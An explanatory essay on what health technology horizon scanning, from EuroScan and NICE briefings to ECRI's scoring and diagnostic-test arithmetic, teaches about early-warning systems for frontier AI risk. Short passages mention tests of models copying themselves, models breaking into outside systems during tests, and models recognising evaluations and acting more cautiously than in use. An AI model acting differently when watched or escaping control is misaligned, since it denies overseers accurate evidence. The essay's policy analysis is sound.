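# What health technology horizon scanning teaches about early-warning systems for AI risk

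## What horizon scanning is, in medicine and in AI

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for developments that may matter soon, so that decision makers can prepare for them. Governments do it in many fields. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* drew on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, covering technologies such as advanced materials and bioengineering. Medicine has used horizon scanning for nearly three decades. Public agencies look for drugs, devices, tests and surgical procedures that are on their way into hospitals, and write short reports on the ones that seem likely to matter. Health agencies also call this work "early awareness and alert".

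More recently, governments, companies and research groups have begun to watch frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) for signs of dangerous abilities. Much like the health agencies, they need to notice the few important developments early among many unimportant ones. The health agencies have done this for longer, and a few have gone back to check how often they were right.

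### Why health systems scan

A publicly funded health system has to budget for each new product, train people to use it and revise its guidelines. If planning starts only after the product arrives, patients wait or the system takes money from something else.

The usual example is sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug that reached Europe in 2014 at a very high price. Vogler recounts in *Ready for the future?* that policy makers openly admitted they had not been prepared for it, and that several governments then asked for a way to learn about drugs long before launch. Systems for doing this had already existed for well over a decade, and Vogler calls the renewed interest in them a second birth.

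Price is only one reason to scan. *Early awareness and alert (EAA) systems*, by Packer, who was at the English scanning centre in its early years, also lists getting technologies evaluated at the right time, so that patients are spared ineffective or unsafe ones and useful ones spread. This evaluation is called health technology assessment (HTA), a study of a drug, device or procedure to advise a health system on whether to use and pay for it. Most health scanning exists to inform HTA. Doctors can take up a new technology too slowly or too fast, and INAHTA's *EuroScan*, a page from the international network of HTA agencies, counts both as reasons to examine a technology more closely.

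Still, most European countries do not use horizon scanning for medicines. In Vogler's 2019 survey of 44 countries, six reported using it systematically, four had some activity and 34 had none. Some governments liked the idea but did not fund it. Vogler's explanation for the low uptake is that horizon scanning takes a lot of money and expert time.

### Who has done it

In the 1980s, the researchers David Banta and Annetine Gelijns recommended a systematic search for new health technologies. A proposal for a European system went to the European Commission in 1993 and failed. In 1997, policy makers and researchers from twelve countries met in Copenhagen, where the options ranged from a simple "mail-box" for swapping national findings to a single international centre with no national ones. *Early identification and assessment of new and emerging health technologies* (Simpson, Packer and colleagues,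 2008) reports that the meeting decided to start with the mail-box.

That became EuroScan, a network of public agencies that formally began in October 1999. By the end of 2007 it had fifteen members from thirteen countries, including Canada, Israel and Australia, and its shared database later grew to almost 3,000 technologies. In 2017 it became a legal entity now known as i-HTS. Its members are mainly in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, according to *OP34 Horizon Scanning A Matter Of Collaboration* (2022).

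England's National Horizon Scanning Centre opened at the University of Birmingham in 1998. Its most important customer was the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what to fund. Packer reports that from 2012 to 2017 the centre, by then renamed, identified 5,810 technologies, of which 4,132 were drugs or cell therapies. About a third of the total were for cancers and other tumours. In 2017 the work moved to Newcastle University's Innovation Observatory, which the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) funds. The observatory announced in *£22 million NIHR investment to strengthen UK health and life sciences innovation* (2025) that it had been awarded £22 million for the five years from April 2026, or £4.4 million a year. Its remit covers devices, diagnostics and digital tools as well as medicines.

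The United States came later, in early 2010, when the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the federal health department, decided that it needed a national system to help it choose which treatments to study. According to *Horizon Scanning Protocol and Operations Manual* (DeLurio, Erinoff and colleagues, 2015), the country had no comprehensive public system before then. ECRI, a non-profit research organisation, ran AHRQ's system under contract until 2015, then ran a successor for the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a funder of medical research. The successor covered six areas, including cancer, dementia and rare diseases. PCORI lists twice-yearly reports from it on potentially disruptive treatments, dated May 2019 to November 2023.

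Eight European countries founded the newest of the main bodies, the International Horizon Scanning Initiative, in October 2019, and it now has nine members. Its purpose is more openly financial. *International Horizon Scanning Initiative*, a page from NCPE, the centre that represents Ireland there, lists fair prices and price reductions among the initiative's aims, along with preparing for disruptive drugs. ECRI also built the initiative's database.

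### One drug, from first signal to follow-up

These bodies have different customers but follow roughly the same steps. A hypothetical drug illustrates them here. The example is modelled on the English system, mostly as *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) describes it.

Suppose a company has developed orvanexine, a weekly injection that may delay kidney failure. A phase II trial in a few hundred patients went well, and the company is now starting phase III, the large trial that regulators generally want before they license a drug. It hopes for a UK licence in about three years.

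In the first step, identification, an analyst at the Innovation Observatory finds the phase III trial in a public registry of clinical trials. The observatory's other main sources are news, press releases and meetings with companies. The registry entry is a signal, meaning early evidence that something important may be coming. The analyst checks UK PharmaScan, a restricted database in which drug companies describe their pipelines, and opens a record with the drug's name, intended patients, trials and likely licensing dates.

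The next step is filtration, in which scanners discard signals that are outside their remit or plainly unimportant, such as a new flavour of an old cough syrup. They keep orvanexine because it is a new medicine of a kind that NICE appraises and its licence is near enough.

Prioritisation ranks the remaining signals, usually by expert scores. Chronic kidney disease is common and dialysis is expensive, so orvanexine ranks high. *Early Awareness and Alert Systems* (Gutierrez-Ibarluzea, Simpson and Benguria-Arrate, 2012) compared 20 agencies and found that 90 percent used set criteria at this stage. Common criteria were the number of patients or burden of disease, the likely clinical benefit, the cost and the expected speed of adoption. In England, NICE makes the final choice from what the observatory sends.

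For the early assessment, analysts write a briefing on what the drug is, who it is for and what the trials have found so far. The findings will be limited because phase III results are not yet available, and an agency that wants an earlier warning has to accept less evidence.

Dissemination means getting the briefing to the people who need it. NICE used to receive briefings 17 to 20 months before the expected licence or launch, and in November 2021 the two bodies extended that lead time to as much as 24 months. A standard NICE appraisal takes at least 245 days from formal referral, and the NHS then normally has three months to fund a drug that NICE recommends. Together these steps take about eleven months, not counting the time NICE needs to choose and define the topic.

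The last step is monitoring, because plans change. If the orvanexine trial slips by a year, somebody has to notice and move the date. Khan and colleagues followed 693 topics that the observatory sent to NICE between April 2017 and October 2021. By November 2021, 137 of them had stopped or stalled, most often because the company had withdrawn its licence application or chosen not to give NICE any evidence. Another 27 had gone back for more monitoring, usually because the observatory had submitted them too early.

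AHRQ's version had ten steps and ran on a different schedule. Librarians scanned sources daily and kept any lead they were unsure about, analysts sorted the leads every week, and a team voted once a month on which to follow. Outside experts then commented on the more advanced topics, and twice a year a report named those with the most potential. The system was meant to guide research spending, and DeLurio and colleagues state that it did not try to predict how much people would use a technology or what it would cost. NICE, by contrast, needs a date, because a briefing that comes a year late is of little use to it.

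### How to count hits and misses

We can measure how well a scanner works with the arithmetic doctors use for diagnostic tests, as Packer does. Doctors compare a test's positive and negative results with who turned out to be ill. In the same way, we can compare the developments a scanner flagged or left unflagged with those that turned out to be important. The example below uses an invented scanner that looked at 1,000 developments.

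| | Proved important | Did not prove important | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of scanned developments that prove important, which here is 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent. Four other measures come from the same table.

- Sensitivity is the share of important developments that the scanner had flagged: 80 of 100, or 80 percent.
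- Specificity is the share of unimportant developments that it had left unflagged: 810 of 900, or 90 percent.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged developments that proved important: 80 of 170, or 47 percent.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged developments that proved unimportant: 810 of 830, or about 98 percent.

The 90 flagged developments that came to nothing are false alarms.

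People easily confuse sensitivity with PPV. A health minister who asks "will you miss the next sofosbuvir?" needs to know the scanner's sensitivity. To decide whether to believe a warning it has already issued, the minister needs its PPV. A high NPV can mean very little. A scanner that never flagged anything would have an NPV of 90 percent here, because 90 percent of developments were unimportant.

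PPV depends heavily on the base rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If only 10 of the 1,000 developments prove important, a scanner that performs as well as before catches 8 of them. It also flags a tenth of the 990 unimportant ones, which makes 99 false alarms. PPV drops from 47 percent to about 7 percent only because important developments are rarer, a problem for anyone who scans for rare events.

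The table is hard to fill in for two reasons. First, someone has to decide what "proved important" means. The later judgement or event that settles this is called the reference standard, and changing it can move many developments from one column to the other. Second, the bottom row should contain every development the scanner could have flagged, including those it never came across, and nobody keeps a list of these.

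### Who watches frontier AI

Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the government, tests advanced models and tracks the wider field. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers what AI agents can do, how well safeguards hold, effects on society and the risk of losing control of AI systems. The institute studies that last risk by giving models simplified versions of worrying tasks, such as copying themselves to other computers or doing AI research. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes it in *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* as the industry's main contact in the US government for testing frontier AI. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Cybersecurity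 Dive reported that the tests were meant to find out whether the models' abilities pose cybersecurity risks. The two bodies also work together, for instance to assess the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act and is concerned with what the law calls systemic risks. The OECD collects reports of harm that AI has already caused or nearly caused. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their own models and have published policies listing the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. Independent groups such as METR also take measurements; METR estimates how long a task an AI agent can finish without help. These organizations worry about many of the same risks: models that help people break into computers or make biological weapons, models that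 speed up AI research faster than anyone can supervise it, and models that act against the wishes of the people running them.

Much of this is closer to testing than to horizon scanning in the health sense. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government described the institute's report as an account of what AI systems can do in controlled tests, not a prediction about the future. A health analyst who opens a file on orvanexine is guessing about a product that no NHS patient can get for another three years. An AI evaluator usually has a finished model to test, which may be weeks from release.

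### A drug has to pass through a gate

The two fields differ mainly in what must happen before a product is used. A drug company has to put most of its patient trials on a public register, and it needs a regulator's licence before it can sell the drug. Each stage takes months or years and leaves a dated record. An AI developer can put a new model to work on its own code and research as soon as the model is good enough, and outsiders may hear of it only at release, or never. Governments have begun to require some reports from developers, but no public registry lists the models in training. According to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, CAISI's agreements provide for tests before public release and after deployment. Even a model tested before release may already have done months of work inside the company.

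Drugs are easier to scan for than other medical technologies, though. A surgeon can try a new technique without anything like a phase III trial, and only 212 of the 5,810 technologies that the English centre identified were something other than drugs, devices or diagnostics, such as procedures. Under INAHTA's definition, an "emerging" device may already have been on sale for up to six months, or be in use at only a few hospitals. An AI model that only its developer's staff can use is also in limited use, but hospitals have more reason than developers to publish what they find.

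The register matters most when a company does not answer questions. Khan and colleagues describe drug makers who did not respond when the observatory asked about their plans for Britain. The observatory still briefed NICE, estimating the likely timing from the trial's phase, location and expected completion date. When an AI developer does not respond, there is no equivalent of a trial entry to consult.

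## Finding signals

A scanner cannot rank a development it has not found, so anything missed at this step is usually not picked up later. Health agencies look for signals in public sources, and some also ask companies directly.

### Librarians first, then analysts

Medical librarians at ECRI did the first scan for AHRQ's system in the United States. Under the manual by DeLurio and colleagues, each librarian checked an assigned set of sources daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly, depending on how often they came out. The sources included medical journals, trade newsletters, blogs, press releases, government documents and the proceedings of professional meetings. The librarians began by looking through what had arrived, without search terms. They also searched databases of journal articles, with a separate strategy for each of AHRQ's priority areas, such as cancer or dementia.

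ECRI also got leads from its own customers, when hospitals and insurers asked about a new procedure or a new use for an old product. A new surgical technique may have no manufacturer to issue a press release, but a hospital considering offering it may well ask for advice.

The librarians worked from written questions. They kept a new drug if it had reached phase III, or phase II if the US regulator had given it a special status such as "breakthrough". They dropped generic copies, animal studies and early genetic research. If a developer called a late-stage product an innovation, the librarians could pass it on for an analyst to assess. It made sense to keep doubtful leads because a bad one takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, while nobody may ever look again at a good one that a librarian has discarded.

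Each lead got a tag for its priority area and sometimes a narrower tag, such as breast cancer. At their weekly review, the analysts grouped leads about the same product into a topic. They tracked rival drugs of the same type separately, because one company may abandon its drug while another brings its own to market. They also gave every lead a status, and an analyst who discarded one had to record a brief reason. If an agency later finds that it missed something important, it can use such a record to check whether its staff never saw the lead or saw it and discarded it.

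### How much does a search miss?

The health technology assessment agency of Galicia, in Spain, measured how often one search found new technologies. *Making Processes Reliable* (Varela-Lema, Punal-Riobóo and colleagues, 2012) describes the search, which covered PubMed, the free US index of medical papers, and looked for title words that mark something as new, within the medical fields of interest. For papers from 2009, it returned 6,228 abstracts, of which 459, about one in 14, described a new or emerging technology or a new use for an existing one.

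To see what the search had missed, the researchers went through all 12,061 abstracts that 14 journals had published that year. They found 35 relevant technologies, of which the search had picked up 29, a sensitivity of 83 percent. This figure covers only detection, the step before anyone judges how important a technology is.

The result is good but imprecise, because with only 35 technologies to find, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 92 percent. The researchers also counted a technology as found if the search caught it within two years of publication, which is a long time for a warning system. A technology that nobody had yet written about in those 14 journals could not count as a miss.

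As publishing grew, the search began to return too many papers. By 2021 it would have returned 26,775 a year, more than four times as many as in 2009. Casal Acción, Puñal-Riobóo and colleagues (2025) describe a narrower version in *Can an active bibliographic search launched in Pubmed be a tool*. It searches titles for phrases such as "novel device" or "innovative procedure" and excludes papers about drugs, food, animals and the environment. The table shows what happened to the papers between the search and the final choice of topics.

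| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers the old search would have returned | 26,775 | 27,230 | 26,247 |
| Papers the new search returned | 3,531 | 2,233 | 3,563 |
| Papers the agency's methodologists kept | 263 | 136 | 69 |
| Technologies the clinicians kept | 55 | 27 | 22 |
| Technologies chosen for a report | 4 | 5 | not yet known |

The new search cut the reading by 88 percent over the three years, and Casal Acción and colleagues call it effective for that reason, but they give no new sensitivity figure. The search left out about 71,000 papers, and we do not know how many useful technologies they covered. It excluded some of them deliberately, because the agency did not want drugs. Anyone who narrows a search should repeat the 2012 test, which mostly takes time.

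The best sources for spotting a new medical device depend on how far it is from the market. For devices less than about three years away, *Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies* (Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Mkwashi and colleagues, 2026) recommends manufacturers' websites, late-stage trials and regulators' databases. For devices in early human trials, it adds funding announcements, news and conference proceedings. Further out, scanners have to rely on patents and laboratory research, where signals are plentiful but few of them can be trusted. The authors already use this scheme in their work at England's Innovation Observatory, but they have not yet formally validated it.

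Spain's national network combines PubMed with the biomedical press and other sources, according to Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025) in *RedETS Horizon Scanning*, and many agencies also consult other agencies' reports. The OECD did this on a larger scale in 2026, when it reviewed 129 technology scanning exercises, ranging from the work of single government units to international initiatives. For that review, Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans* brought together 64 openly available scans. The OECD found that interpreting early signals remains difficult and called for robust standards and more collaboration. Collaboration saves work, but agencies that copy from each other's lists can end up with the same gaps.

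### What language models do in this step

*Adapting To Change* (Khan, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Innovation Observatory uses software alongside its analysts to gather and sift information about new medicines. The software matters more as the workload grows. After changes in British drug regulation, the observatory also had to start covering trials in Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Singapore.

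The best measurements of language models come from systematic reviews, a related task in which researchers try to find every study that answers a set question. They first have to discard thousands of irrelevant abstracts, much as a scanner does. Researchers in this field usually call sensitivity "recall".

*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three models on five reviews, each with 485 to 3,966 studies to screen. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90 to 100 percent of the eligible studies and saved roughly 62 to 97 percent of the reading. Qwen 2.5 saved more reading but found only 77 to 89 percent of the eligible studies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, two Llama models found only 67.5 and 80 percent of the eligible studies, and the researchers concluded that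 neither could exclude papers on its own.

Automated screening saves less work when no misses are acceptable. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* found combinations of models and prompts that missed nothing, but these saved at most 42 percent of the work. *Reframing workload saving in LLM-assisted screening* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Sciurti and colleagues in which a majority vote among three small models saved 79 to 91 percent of the work, with high but imperfect sensitivity. Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested, so current systems would probably do better.

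A model with 90 percent recall would miss five or six of the 55 technologies that the Galician agency's clinicians kept in 2021. Only four of the 55 went on to a report, and if the model's misses were random, it would have about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one of those four. An agency might accept this if the time saved let it search several more sources.

Horizon scanning is also a vaguer task than a systematic review, because a reviewer can tell the model exactly which patients and treatments count, while a scanner wants anything that might turn out to matter. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, ran into this problem when they asked Microsoft's Copilot, in April 2024, about early signs of disease outbreaks. It suggested symptom reports, social media trends, environmental changes and odd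 animal behaviour. It gave nearly the same answer when they asked about signs that an outbreak would spread beyond its starting point. They recommend AI for many parts of scanning but want people to check its output.

People watching for AI risks can use the same tools as health scanners, with little change, to read AI papers, code repositories and company announcements. However, these tools only help with what somebody has published.

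### Asking the companies

The English scanners ask companies for information they have not published. They hold regular "pipeline meetings" with drug makers and consult UK PharmaScan, which Vogler traces to a joint effort by the Department of Health and the drug industry's trade association. Companies are supposed to open a confidential record in PharmaScan three years before a drug becomes available in Britain or when phase III starts, whichever is earlier, and to keep it up to date until launch. Leeneman, Blommestein and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating international collaboration on horizon scanning for pharmaceuticals* that a record includes details of the drug and its trials, the regulatory plans, and the expected cost and effect on budgets. When a company changes a record, the observatory and NICE receive a notice.

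The public trial registry would show that a phase III trial of orvanexine, the invented kidney drug, had started and roughly when it should end. PharmaScan could add when the company means to apply for a British licence and what it expects the drug to cost the NHS. A health service needs both facts to plan, but a company has little reason to publish either.

Accounts differ on how much scanners depend on the database. According to its website, UK PharmaScan is the primary source for all of the UK's national scanning organisations. Khan and colleagues, who scan at the observatory, check it only after finding a drug elsewhere. Their account is probably closer to daily practice. Checking the database second is also safer, because a scanner who starts from public sources can notice when a company has left a drug out.

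Britain has recently given companies a stronger reason to fill in the records. NICE (2026) announced that a new route for medicines opened fully on April 1, 2026. On this route, NICE publishes its recommendation at the same time as the regulator grants the licence, so patients get the drug three to six months sooner. According to the government's guidance, *Get medicines to NHS patients earlier via the MHRA-NICE aligned pathway*, a company can join only if it registered the drug on PharmaScan at least three years before the expected licence. The route is optional, so a company that prefers not to disclose a drug that early loses only the extra months of sales.

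The International Horizon Scanning Initiative, by contrast, decided against having companies enter their own data. When Leeneman and colleagues suggested it, the initiative's board refused because it wants to stay independent of companies and avoid disputes over confidential information. The decision makes it harder to get some of the information members need. When Leeneman and colleagues asked members which facts about a drug they most needed, the most common answers were its exact use, the number of patients and the cost. Of these, the cost is the hardest to find in public sources.

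The same study proposes a simple check on whether such a database covers enough. Each year the initiative would count how many of the drugs and new uses that the European regulator had approved were already in its database. This works because the regulator publishes a complete list of approvals. No complete list of new AI abilities exists, so nobody can say what share of them a scanner found.

The English scanners used meetings and databases, but concluded that only compulsory notification by manufacturers would catch everything. Devices are harder to catch than drugs. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues note that a low-risk device may not need a clinical trial, and that manufacturers typically update or replace devices within 18 to 24 months. A small firm can start selling a product before any scanner has heard of the firm.

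### Where signals about AI come from

Like medical devices, AI models change quickly and need no trial. People who monitor AI models use several kinds of sources, which differ in what they can show, how late they arrive and who controls them.

Research papers are the closest match to what ECRI's librarians read, and they can describe a new method or ability in detail. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites a paper describing teams of AI agents that exploited software flaws still unknown to the software's makers. Academic papers tend to appear months after the work, and a developer may choose never to publish its own. Mulani and Whittlestone point out in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that AI companies used to publish the computing power and design behind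 their large models. OpenAI stopped doing so with GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Once a model is public, outsiders can often run a benchmark on it within days, and several years of scores show a trend. Although a benchmark's creators choose its tasks, model developers decide which scores to advertise and sometimes train on material that contains the answers. When the best models get nearly everything right, a benchmark can no longer show whether the next model is better, so people scanning for AI risks have to keep replacing their benchmarks.

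Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. Outsiders can then test and modify the model without asking permission, which provides very good evidence. But this evidence comes late, when the developer can no longer take back the copies. Dangerous abilities often appear first in closed models, whose developers control access. *Coordinated Disclosure* observes that it keeps getting cheaper to train a model that matches the best earlier ones, which puts the same abilities within reach of many more developers. A worrying result from a closed model can therefore be an early warning about the open-weight models that follow.

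Evaluators such as the AI Security Institute can look for things that public benchmarks leave out, including whether a model can help someone make weapons. They may see a model before release, but often only a few weeks before, and generally because the developer has agreed to it. Mulani and Whittlestone argue that early access alone is not enough. A company may have run tests that the government lacks the skills to run. It also knows things about a model, even before training has finished, that nobody can learn by using it.

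Developers publish some of this, usually in a long report that comes out with a new model. These reports can contain facts that no outsider could have collected. In 2026, for instance, several developers disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. But the developer chooses what to include and normally publishes nothing about a model it keeps for its own use.

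Incident databases, such as the OECD's, often rely on news stories. They provide the best evidence that a danger is real outside the laboratory but the least warning, because the harm has usually already happened. What they include depends largely on what journalists and victims report, so they will miss a fraud case if the victim never learns that the voice on the telephone came from an AI. A rise in recorded incidents may also mean only that more people have started to report them.

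Whistleblowers can be the earliest source. An employee may know what a model can do while it is still in training, or about test results that managers would rather not publish. A warning system can make it easier for whistleblowers to come forward, but it cannot rely on them. Nobody can predict when one will speak up, the information comes from one person who risks a job or a lawsuit, and outsiders often cannot check it.

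Developers therefore hold most of the early information about AI, and most of what outsiders can collect for themselves comes late.

### Two proposals for earlier reports

Mulani and Whittlestone wrote their proposal in 2023 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, after interviewing researchers, British officials and staff at AI companies. Their proposal resembles PharmaScan. Developers of the most capable models would voluntarily send the government a "training run report" before training, ideally at least a month ahead, and add to it during training and before and after release.

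The reports would cover what the model can do, including the results of every test for dangerous abilities such as hacking or weapon design. They would also cover how much computing power the company used, for how long, on which chips and where. Companies have to plan and budget for computing power before training starts, and more of it has generally meant more capable models, so the figures give a rough idea of how capable a coming model will be. But a month before training is short notice compared with PharmaScan's three years.

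The scheme would be small, with a policy manager and two technical experts. Mulani and Whittlestone see two main risks. The first is that secrets could leak to competitors or criminals, so only a few trusted officials would see the full reports. The second, which is harder to deal with, is that a company may look less hard for dangerous abilities if it has to report every one it finds. They suggest that the government promise to use the information only in certain ways, and perhaps offer companies some protection from liability. Drug makers have less room to cut back on testing, because they cannot get a licence without running trials.

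*Coordinated Disclosure*, a proposal from IAPS, is based on a practice in computer security. A researcher who discovers a software flaw normally tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. IAPS proposes a similar process for AI abilities that could cause serious harm. "Finders", such as developers or independent researchers, would report an ability to a "coordinator" inside the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond, before the public heard about them. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.

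In one of its two worked examples, a developer finds a new hacking ability in a model before release, which gives the government and AI companies a chance to use the same ability to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, an open-source biology tool turns out to help design pathogens. No large AI company is involved in that case, so the scheme also has to take reports from independent researchers. Including them is an advantage over GovAI's plan, which covers only leading developers.

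The IAPS scheme depends on finders knowing what to report, and many of the experts interviewed for the paper thought that current definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. If the duty to report is vague, cautious companies will report everything, and the coordinator may be overwhelmed. The paper mentions the American hotline for child abuse images, which has had trouble handling the reports it gets. Companies may also withhold reports if they are not sure that the law protects them. ECRI's librarians could keep every doubtful lead because analysts sorted the leads each week, and an AI coordinator would need enough staff to do the same.

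The proposal also built on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Legislatures have since put other requirements into law.

### What developers must report by law

The European Union's AI Act has the earliest trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of knowing that the model will pass it, so a notice can arrive during training. Developers must also test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details, including a report to the AI Office around the time of each model's launch. The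 Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it may not apply to a model that a company keeps internal.

California goes further on internal use. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set out. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. When they release a new model, they must publish a report on it. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous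 way to do so inside the company.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It was due to take effect in January 2027.

These laws give governments only some of what the English scanners wanted from manufacturers. They apply only above thresholds of computing power and, for California's strictest duties, revenue, so a small firm with a dangerous biology tool may not have to report to anyone. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. The European notice comes earlier, but it is hard to predict what a model will be able to do from the size of its training run. California's internal-use summaries come closest to an early account of dangerous abilities, but each company writes its own and submits it to the state in confidence.

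### Do tests show how a model behaves in use?

Much of what developers report, both under these laws and voluntarily, is test results. Critics object that a model may behave differently once people start using it. Some of the difference is in ability. A determined user with better tools or more attempts may later get a model to do something that testers could not. A model may also do well on tidy test problems but get stuck in a real company's messy network.

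Test results may not show how a drug or an AI model will perform in ordinary use. Medicine has a mild form of this problem, since patients in trials are often younger and healthier than those who later take the drug. The problem can be worse with AI, because a model can pick up clues that it is being tested and act more cautiously than it would elsewhere.

The objection is much stronger against reassuring results than against alarming ones. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, it can evidently do at least that much. If it fails or refuses, the testers may have used the wrong tools, or the model may have recognised the test. So a scanner should record with each result which tools the model had, how many attempts it got and whether it showed signs of recognising the test. Without these notes, nobody can later tell whether the model lacked the ability or just didn't show it.

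## Filtering and scoring what is found

A good search finds more than anyone can study, so scanners have to filter and rank the results. All 20 agencies in the survey by Gutierrez-Ibarluzea and colleagues filtered what they found, 18 of them by a formal procedure. In 60 percent of the agencies, the staff mainly did the filtering themselves. Others gave the job to a scientific board, individual experts or the policy makers who would receive the reports.

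The American system that ECRI ran for AHRQ is the easiest to analyze because its manual covers every step from the first question to the archive.

### Four questions and a vote

ECRI's analysts had to make a case for each topic before it could enter the system. According to DeLurio and colleagues, they worked through four questions in order:

1. Does the technology claim to address an unmet need?
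2. Is it in late-phase development for the American market, or can hospitals adopt it without a regulator's approval?
3. Is it a new or innovative way to address the need?
4. Would its adoption change or disrupt health care?

ECRI defined "unmet need" broadly, as any gap in detecting, treating or managing a disease or in delivering care. The manual's main example is Zostavax, a shingles vaccine, because nothing had prevented the disease before it. But a pill taken once a day instead of three times could also qualify, since patients often forget doses. The maker of almost any product can claim to fill such a gap, so the first question probably screened out few products.

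The question about stage removed more. In its first two years the system accepted products at very early stages, and the team considered more than 1,700 topics. In January 2013 ECRI limited the scope to later stages. The number of topics under consideration fell by nearly half, though a drop in new leads also contributed.

For the fourth question, analysts had a list of eleven possible effects, such as a shift of care from hospital to home, new training for doctors, or a change in costs. Orvanexine, the invented kidney drug, would pass all four questions. Dialysis is a poor substitute for working kidneys, the drug is entering phase III, we suppose it works in a new way, and dialysis clinics would have fewer patients if the drug succeeded.

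Once a month the analysts presented their candidates to the whole team, including the librarians, who looked up answers during the discussion. The team then voted, and a topic needed a majority to be included. The project manager had an extra vote to break ties. In the first two years fewer than 1 percent of votes were ties and fewer than 5 percent were close. This shows that the team applied its criteria consistently, but not that its choices were right, because people who train together and talk before they vote tend to agree.

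Each accepted topic received one of two statuses. "Track only" meant that late-phase trials were under way but had no results yet. Librarians kept adding new material to the files on these topics, but nobody studied them in detail. "Advance to target" meant that at least some late-phase results on safety and efficacy were available, and an analyst then wrote a full profile.

Orvanexine would start as "track only" at AHRQ and might keep that status for two years, until the phase III results came out. By then the English scanners would probably have sent NICE a briefing. AHRQ could wait because it had no launch date to meet.

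### Seven scores, each with a reason

Five to eight experts received the profile. It quoted trial results verbatim from the researchers or company, with no interpretation from ECRI.

Four or five ECRI experts, excluding the analysts who had compiled the profile, commented first. If they saw high potential, two or three outside experts commented as well. If they disagreed with each other or saw little potential, the team met to decide whether to ask outside experts. This saved the outside experts' time, but it also let ECRI's staff drop a topic before anyone else had seen it.

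The experts scored seven parameters from 1 to 4, where 1 usually meant "none" and 4 meant "large":

1. Importance of the unmet need
2. Potential to improve patients' health
3. Potential to affect health disparities, meaning unequal access to care or unequal quality of care
4. Potential to disrupt the way health care is delivered
5. Potential for acceptance, with separate scores for clinicians and for patients
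6. Potential impact on health care costs
7. Overall potential to fulfil the unmet need

They also had to write a reason for every score. The scores for costs and disparities are nearly useless without the reason because they measure the size of an effect but not its direction, so a drug that would save billions and a drug that would cost billions both get a 4.

ECRI settled on these parameters after a pilot in which more than 40 experts commented on 285 topics. It found that a few broad parameters let every kind of expert comment usefully without taking up too much time. A researcher, for example, may know a lot about patient outcomes and very little about hospital staffing.

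Twice a year, ECRI calculated each topic's mean and median scores. The analysts began with the topics at or above those levels for their medical area, then also read the comments on the rest, in case an odd rating had lowered an important topic's score. Where the comments and scores disagreed, the comments took priority. DeLurio and colleagues explain that experts who give similar reasons may still give different numbers, so the scores served only as a first signal.

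The team then voted on which topics to report as potentially high-impact, up to 20 in each area, and recorded its reasons for leaving a topic out. Analysts judged each topic against the others in its area at the time, so a topic could lose its place when stronger ones arrived, even if nothing about it had changed.

### Experts with something to gain

The person who knows most about a new heart valve may well have helped design it. ECRI asked every expert to declare financial conflicts of interest, such as consulting fees, and intellectual ones, such as research in progress. It did not automatically exclude experts with conflicts, because they often knew things nobody else did, including how the developer planned to get the product into use.

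Each topic could have at most two experts with a conflict of interest. If there were more, those who knew less about the subject were replaced. The limit also applied to people with a reason to want the product to fail, for instance because they worked on a competing one. ECRI's own experts could not own shares in drug, biotechnology or device companies or take gifts from the industry.

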